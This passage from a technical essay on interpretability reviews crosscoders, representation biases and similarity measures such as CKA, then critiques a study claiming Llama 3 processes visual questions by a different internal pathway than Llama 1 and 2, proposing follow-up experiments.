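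Hu and colleagues measured how context moves the representations of words, but they didn't test how the models then use those representations, so this is still evidence about geometry. The results suggest one reason why steering vectors transfer imperfectly. A context moves different words in different directions, and the main direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation, so a single steering vector misses most of that pattern even in the model it came from.

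### Crosscoders

A similarity score measures how much two models differ without identifying what differs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that can help to name the differences. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a few active features from a large dictionary, to two models at once. Each feature i has one activation fᵢ, computed from both models' hidden states, and a separate vector for each model. The crosscoder learns to rebuild both states:

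h_A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … and h_B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

(Constant terms are left out.) If a feature responds to legal language, aᵢ is its direction in model A and bᵢ its direction in model B. Researchers judge how exclusive it is to A from the lengths of the two vectors:

exclusivity to A = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means A uses it and B barely does. Because the scale of each residual stream is arbitrary, the ratio makes sense only if both models' states have comparable sizes.

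#### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply the method to models with different architectures. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a feature reserved for one model could help rebuild only that model's states. They trained the dictionary on 100 million matched pairs of hidden states from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.

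Qwen's reserved part contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Llama's reserved part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none when the researchers transferred it to the other model with a linear map. The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about beforehand.

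"Exclusive" here refers only to the direction a model uses to represent an idea. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party but represent it in a way that no linear map connects to Qwen's version.

#### Known artefacts

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features a crosscoder marks as exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Several artefacts of training contribute to this.

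An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. Reserving some features for individual models counters that tendency. In artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

The penalty that keeps few features active can also make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to one. Suppose a feature's vector has length 3 in a chat model and 0.2 in its base model. Setting the short vector to zero lowers the penalty and barely affects the reconstruction, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. To avoid this, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activations in each batch. With this method, they found chat-specific features that do affect behaviour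 (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. Results also vary between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and some narrower pro-China features in only two or three. Failing to find an exclusive feature is therefore weak evidence that two models agree.

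### Why simple features dominate

Similarity scores can also mislead because some features account for more of a network's activity than others that matter just as much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that classifies each input in two ways, one based on a simple linear feature and the other on a complicated nonlinear one. The network learned both classifications perfectly, and its last step reads both features in the same way. Yet in the layer before that step, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

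This makes RSA misleading, because RSA compares the distances between inputs. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look especially similar to each other.

The order of learning partly explains the gap between easy and hard features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that features learned earlier or seen more often take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

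The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several incompatible ways. Take two switches and the question of whether exactly one is on. One network can record whether at least one switch is on and whether both are. Another can record whether only the left one is on and whether only the right one is:

| Switches on | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
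| Left only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Right only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network 1 computes the answer by subtracting its second number from its first, and network 2 by adding its two numbers. They always give the same answer, but their CKA is 0.2, below the average of 0.6 for randomly shuffled rows. No function can convert either network's states into the other's, because each network has identical states for two cases that the other distinguishes. A stitch trained on the task would still succeed because it only has to preserve the answer, but one trained to match hidden states would fail.

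#### Objections and replies

One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the two features are computed differently and the gap in variance has real effects. For example, it affects how much the hidden state must change to alter the output. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers still draw biased conclusions if they treat variance as a measure of importance. They also stress that the high similarity scores aren't false. The network trained on both tasks resembles the easy-task network because they share a computation, but it is a mistake to assume that they share everything.

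The original experiments found similar distortions with cosine similarity, so switching measures may not solve the problem. Giving every direction equal weight would overcount noise. In the small network above, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, so equal weighting would mostly compare dimensions that have no effect on it.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of a system processing information that no simple readout would find. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats. Real models' representations could agree because of such constraints, or mainly because every network learns the same easy features. The main experiments used small networks, although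 similar biases also appeared in transformers.

### From a similarity score to a claim about mechanism

A CKA of 0.9 between two models at some layer does not show that they handle negation in the same way. The score has no bearing on that claim unless the texts used to compute it include matched sentences with and without negation. Even then, negation may account for too little variance to affect the score, as in models A and B at the start of this section. Probes tested on new sentences can establish whether negation is readable in both models.

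To show that the models use the information, researchers have to change it. They can replace the part of the hidden state that encodes negation with the corresponding part from the opposite sentence, and check whether both models change their answers in the same cases. They should also run the control from Xie and colleagues, in which a vector of the same size from an unrelated sentence with the same answer should work less well. Side effects on unrelated text should be equal in both models, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, so that a stronger intervention isn't mistaken for a closer match.

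Similar effects can still come from different mechanisms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that what a state represents depends partly on the later components that use it, so anyone making a claim about mechanism also has to identify which attention heads or feed-forward parts use the negation signal in each model. The behavioural tests should include inputs on which rival mechanisms would give different answers, such as the unusual sentence pairs used to test the BERT models.

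Even a successful intervention can leave part of the mechanism undiscovered. Lampinen and colleagues warn that strongly intervening on one feature can overwhelm a second route to the same answer, making the route through that feature look like the only one. Researchers also tend to intervene on features that probes or principal components have already identified, and these methods are biased towards the simple features that account for the most variance.

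## What the Llama 1, 2 and 3 comparison shows

Horawalavithana and colleagues built three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to test whether a newer language model makes a better vision-language model. Most of their April 2026 paper is about test scores, but it also claims that Llama 3 reaches its answers by a different pathway from Llama 1 and 2. They base this claim on a short analysis of internal vectors near the end of the paper.

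### The experiment and its results

The three models are built on Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with the same vision encoder, training data and code. They use NeVA, a design in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors and a small trained projection converts these into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. The first of two training stages aligns the encoder with the language model. In the second, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the encoder's weights stay fixed while the projection and the language model change.

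The internal analysis uses 1,000 questions from VQA-Scene, a set of yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes. The scenes come from *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), which asked people to change a scene slightly so that the answer to the same question flipped. For example, moving the sun into open sky changes the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" Ten people answered each question. A model earns a third of a mark for each person who gave the same answer, up to one full mark per question.

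| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Mean confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Peak magnitude | 82.2 | 46.5 | 14.6 |
| Adjacent-layer cosine, earlier layers | about 0.1 to 0.2 | up to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| Adjacent-layer cosine, deeper layers | near zero and negative | near zero, a spike at layer 28, then negative | falls gradually, never negative |

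Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. The last three rows describe "context vectors", which the team recorded for the answer token after self-attention in each of the 32 layers. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates. In Llama 1, their average magnitude rises steeply to a peak at layer 31, then drops to 50.2 in the last layer.

The team also correlated the models' scores question by question. The correlation was 0.907 between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but −0.266 and −0.209 between Llama 3 and the two older models. Llama 3 therefore tended to score higher on questions where the older models scored lower.

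The paper reports cosines between consecutive layers of the same model, although it describes the analysis as a comparison of representations "across models at each layer". It therefore doesn't directly measure how similar the three models' representations are. Raw cosines between models would have no fixed meaning because the models' coordinates don't match, but CKA or mutual k-NN could have been used instead.

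### From different profiles to a different pathway

The paper's argument has three steps:

1. The models have different magnitude and cosine profiles.
2. They therefore process information differently. Llama 3 refines its answer a little at every layer, while Llama 1 and 2 reorganise their representations in the deeper layers.
3. This may explain why Llama 3 solves different questions.

The paper adds that two models whose activations differ this much in size and variability probably won't give the same outputs. A copy of a model with rescaled vectors but identical outputs is a counterexample. The paper's own results also count against the claim to some extent, because Llama 1 and Llama 2 give the most similar answers of any pair even though the peak magnitude in Llama 1 is 1.8 times that in Llama 2.

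### Which vectors the team recorded

The second step depends on what a context vector is. "After self-attention" could mean before or after the output projection, but the vector isn't a hidden state in either case. The low cosines in the table therefore don't conflict with the values near 1 that researchers usually find between neighbouring hidden states.

The wording suggests that the vectors are taken before the output projection. The paper calls them the "context layer output", and NeVA runs on NeMo, NVIDIA's training framework, which builds on the company's Megatron code. In a copy of that code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the variable context_layer holds the attention weights multiplied by the values, and the output projection is applied afterwards.

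With newer versions of the code, it is less clear which vector the team recorded. NVIDIA's *core.transformer.attention* page lists the attention calculation and the output projection as separate components. Recording the output of the first component gives the vector before the projection, while recording the output of the whole attention module gives the vector after it. According to NVIDIA's *memory optimizations* page, NeMo's support for grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, runs through this newer code. Llama 1 and 2 could have run on either version. The team probably recorded the vector before the projection, but only its extraction script could confirm this.

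#### Before the projection

If the team recorded the vectors before the output projection, rescaling the weights could change the magnitude profiles without changing the model's answers. Dividing the value matrices in layer 31 of Llama 1 by 5.6 would lower the magnitude there from 82.2 to about 14.6, the figure for Llama 3. Multiplying that layer's output projection by 5.6 would cancel the change before it reached the residual stream. Repeating this in the other layers, with a different factor for each, could give Llama 1 the same magnitude profile as Llama 3.

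The signs of the cosines are just as easy to change. Multiplying both the values and the output projection of one layer by −1 reverses its context vector, which changes the sign of its cosines with both neighbouring layers but leaves the model's outputs the same. One can work up from layer 1, doing this to each layer whose average cosine with the layer below is negative, until no average cosine between consecutive layers is negative. Under this reading, an equivalent copy of Llama 1 would have no negative transitions, which is the property the paper emphasises in Llama 3.

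Nobody did this to the real models, and training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages pairing a huge value matrix with a tiny output projection. The gap between 82.2 and 14.6 therefore probably reflects something about how Meta trained these models, but we can't tell from the profile alone whether it affects how they answer.

#### After the projection

If the team recorded the vectors after the projection, the vectors are attention updates, which all use the coordinates of the residual stream. The cosines are then meaningful within each model, and magnitudes can be compared between layers of one model, though still not between models.

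Even so, a positive cosine between two updates is not a sign of gradual refinement. Take a residual stream of (10, 0) and two models whose feed-forward parts add nothing:

| | First update | Second update | Cosine between updates | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 1 | (10, 10) |
| Model Q | (0, 5) | (0, −5) | −1 | (10, 0) |

Model P has the smooth profile that the paper associates with refinement, but its stream turns by 45 degrees, whereas Model Q has a sharp reversal between layers and its stream ends where it started. The cosines between neighbouring hidden states don't show this difference either, because they are similar in the two models (0.89 and 0.95 in P, 0.89 and 0.89 in Q). Negative cosines in the deeper layers of Llama 1 could therefore mean that those layers partly cancel one another and change the stream less than the consistent updates in Llama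 3 do.

Crossing zero has no special importance. A fall in the cosine from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the angle from 87 to 93 degrees, so the updates are nearly unrelated in both cases. The study also has no chance baseline, such as the cosine between one question's update and another question's update at the next layer.

The team also didn't record the updates from the feed-forward part of each layer, which may matter more than attention in the layers where the profiles diverge. In the pruning tests on Llama-2-7B described earlier, removing the attention part of the last layer barely affected prediction, while removing its feed-forward part did serious damage. A claim about how a model forms its final answer should therefore account for the feed-forward updates.

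### Grouped-query attention and normalisation

The paper suggests that the vectors in Llama 3 are smaller because of grouped-query attention and "improved normalization strategies", but neither explanation fits well with what is known about the three models.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, whereas in ordinary attention each head has its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 heads and 8 sets, so four heads share each set. Meta's stated purpose is to generate text faster and with less memory.

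Sharing keys and values doesn't by itself make the context vectors shorter. Copying each shared set four times would give an ordinary attention layer with 32 sets and exactly the same context vectors. Grouped-query attention could still affect magnitudes indirectly by changing what a model learns, but the study doesn't test this.

It also can't explain the drop in magnitude from 82.2 to 46.5 between the first two generations. A printout of a 32-layer Llama 2 model in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) shows key and value projections with all 4,096 outputs, so each head has its own keys and values rather than sharing them.

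Llama 2 already used RMSNorm, and the changes that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists don't include a new normalisation method. The paper describes the architecture as not significantly different from the earlier generations and attributes Llama 3's better performance mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training. The data and the scale of training are more plausible causes of the smaller vectors than normalisation, although no one has tested them either.

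### Whether the different answers need a different pathway

The negative correlations are the most interesting result in the study, and with 1,000 questions they are too large to be noise. But they may have a simple explanation. Suppose two models extract exactly the same evidence from four pictures, and one answers "yes" when the evidence is above 0.3 while the other requires 0.7:

| Correct answer | Evidence for "yes" | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
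|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | yes, right | yes, right |
| No | 0.6 | yes, wrong | no, right |
| Yes | 0.4 | yes, right | no, wrong |
| No | 0.1 | no, right | no, right |

Both models score 75%, and the correlation between their scores is −0.33. That is more negative than either correlation in the study, although these two models differ only in the last step.

The twelve examples in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. Llama 1 and Llama 2 agree on all of them, answering "yes" to ten, while Llama 3 answers "no" to nine. Twelve examples are too few to show whether the explanation is right, but the team could check it in minutes by counting the "yes" answers in the full set.

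The accuracy figures are another reason to suspect a general preference for one answer. On the full balanced test set, Zhang and colleagues found that always answering "no" scores 63.85% by the same metric. Such a high score is possible because people often disagree, and then either answer can earn full marks. If seven people think a table looks sturdy and three don't, "yes" and "no" both count as correct. A small network that was not given the pictures scored 63.33% after training on balanced data and 65.98% after training on unbalanced data. Llama 1 and 2 score lower than always answering "no", and Llama 3 scores less than two points higher.

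The baselines could differ slightly on the 1,000 questions in the Llama study. Still, the three models may be using the pictures very little on this test. The best model in *Yin and Yang* reached 74.65%, though it had the advantage of reading a list of each scene's objects and their positions instead of an image.

The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks. If each answer is either right or wrong, the 2.3-point gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, because the two models often succeed on different questions. The gap between Llama 1 and Llama 2 is smaller, at 1.5 points, but its standard error is only about 0.7 points because these two succeed on nearly the same questions.

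#### Confidence

The paper also argues that the models will arrive at different answers because Llama 1 and 2 put nearly all the probability on one answer, while Llama 3 spreads it out more. But confidence doesn't determine which answer ranks highest. If "yes" has a raw score of 1 and "no" has 0, the probability of "yes" is 0.73. Multiplying both scores by 12 raises that probability to more than 0.9999, but the top answer is "yes" in both cases.

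Llama 3 seems less overconfident, because its average confidence of 0.73 is much closer to its accuracy of 65.6%. However, these two averages aren't enough to show that it is better calibrated. A model that reported 0.73 for every question could have the same averages, even though its confidence wouldn't indicate which answers were right. The usual test is to group answers by confidence and check whether the groups with higher confidence are more accurate.

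### What else changed between the models

There is one model per generation and one training run per model, so the study can't separate the effect of a generation from anything else that differs. Llama 3 stands apart from the other two in many ways:

| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned before the study | no | no | yes |
| Size of vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | about 128,000 |
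| Sets of keys and values per layer | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Width of the feed-forward part | 11,008 | 11,008 | 14,336 |
| Sequence length in training for the study | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The paper treats the similar cosine profiles and similar answers of Llama 1 and 2 as support for its explanation. But any property on which Llama 1 and 2 are similar and Llama 3 differs would match the answers as well as the cosines do. The three models form only three pairs, and two of them include Llama 3.

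Instruction tuning is a serious confound because it trains a model how to respond to questions and could easily change how readily the model says "yes". The tokeniser matters too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. A 40-character question would thus take about 10 tokens instead of 13. Each model also learned its own projection from the image encoder. So although the three models received the same pictures and words, their first layers received different vectors, and different numbers of them.

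The vectors were measured after the models had been trained on images, which changed the language models' own weights. Repeating that training with a different random seed might produce a different profile or a different preference for "yes". In the BERT models described earlier, changing only the fine-tuning seed made a large difference to accuracy on unusual sentence pairs.

### What the study does well

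The experiment is a careful test of swapping one language model for another, whereas many comparisons of vision-language models change the encoder and the data at the same time. The first training stage produced similar results with all three language models. Their average ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with a reference caption, were 0.064, 0.069 and 0.064 on captions for scientific figures. Later differences are therefore unlikely to come from one model having failed to connect with the encoder.

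The behavioural finding is also useful whatever its cause. Two models whose average accuracies differ by only a few points can answer largely different questions correctly, and the averages don't show this. A developer who replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 would see a small improvement in average accuracy, but many answers that used to be right would become wrong.

A test on earthquake maps shows an even larger change. On questions about an epicentre's coordinates, Llama 1 and 2 scored 0% and Llama 3 scored 76.5%. In the paper's two coordinate examples, the older models named nearby towns or cities, while Llama 3 gave a latitude and longitude, though hundreds of kilometres from the right place. At least part of the gain evidently came from answering with coordinates instead of place names. These results don't depend on the context vectors.

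### A study that could test the claim

A follow-up could start with the models' answers, because this part needs no new training. For each model, the researchers would shift the threshold between "yes" and "no" until the model gave each answer half the time, then recompute the correlations between models. They would also score the scenes in pairs, giving credit only when a model answered both versions of a scene correctly. A model that ignores the picture gets zero on this test, and the best model in *Yin and Yang* got 34.73%. If the negative correlations disappeared after the shift, a different pathway would have little left to explain.

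If they remained, the next step would be to train more models. Adding Llama 2 Chat and the base version of Llama 3.1 would help separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of generation. Five runs of each of the five models, with different seeds, would show how much profiles and answers vary when the language model stays the same. Outsiders can't repeat Meta's pretraining, so even 25 runs would support conclusions about these five models more than about generations in general. Repeating the work with larger models from each generation would help support the broader conclusions.

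For every run, the researchers would record the residual stream after each layer and the attention and feed-forward updates after their projections. They would read these at the position that predicts the answer, one before the answer token. Before comparing the models, they would repeat the analysis on an equivalent copy of Llama 2 with rescaled values and a rotated stream, and discard any measure that differed between the copy and the original.

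The cross-model comparison announced in the paper could then use CKA and mutual k-NN on the same 1,000 questions, with null calibration to remove chance similarity. The shuffling in the calibration should move the two versions of a scene as a pair, because they share a question. The comparison would test whether similarity is lower between Llama 2 and Llama 3 than between two runs of Llama 2.

Finally, the paired scenes are well suited to an intervention because the question is the same and the pictures differ in only one detail. The researchers can take the hidden state at a chosen layer from the model's run on one version, insert it into the run on the other, and measure how much the answer changes. They would repeat this at all 32 layers, using only pairs that the model answers correctly. This may require more than 1,000 questions, but the balanced test set has 5,328 altered scenes. As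 a control, they would insert a state from an unrelated question with the same answer, to rule out a general push towards "yes" or "no".

If the paper's account is right, the effect of the swap should build up steadily with depth in Llama 3. In Llama 1 and 2, it should stay small until about layer 20, where the cosines fall, and then rise sharply. If the curves for all three models rose at the same depth, or differed no more than the curves for two runs of one model, the claim about late reorganisation would be wrong, regardless of the context vectors.
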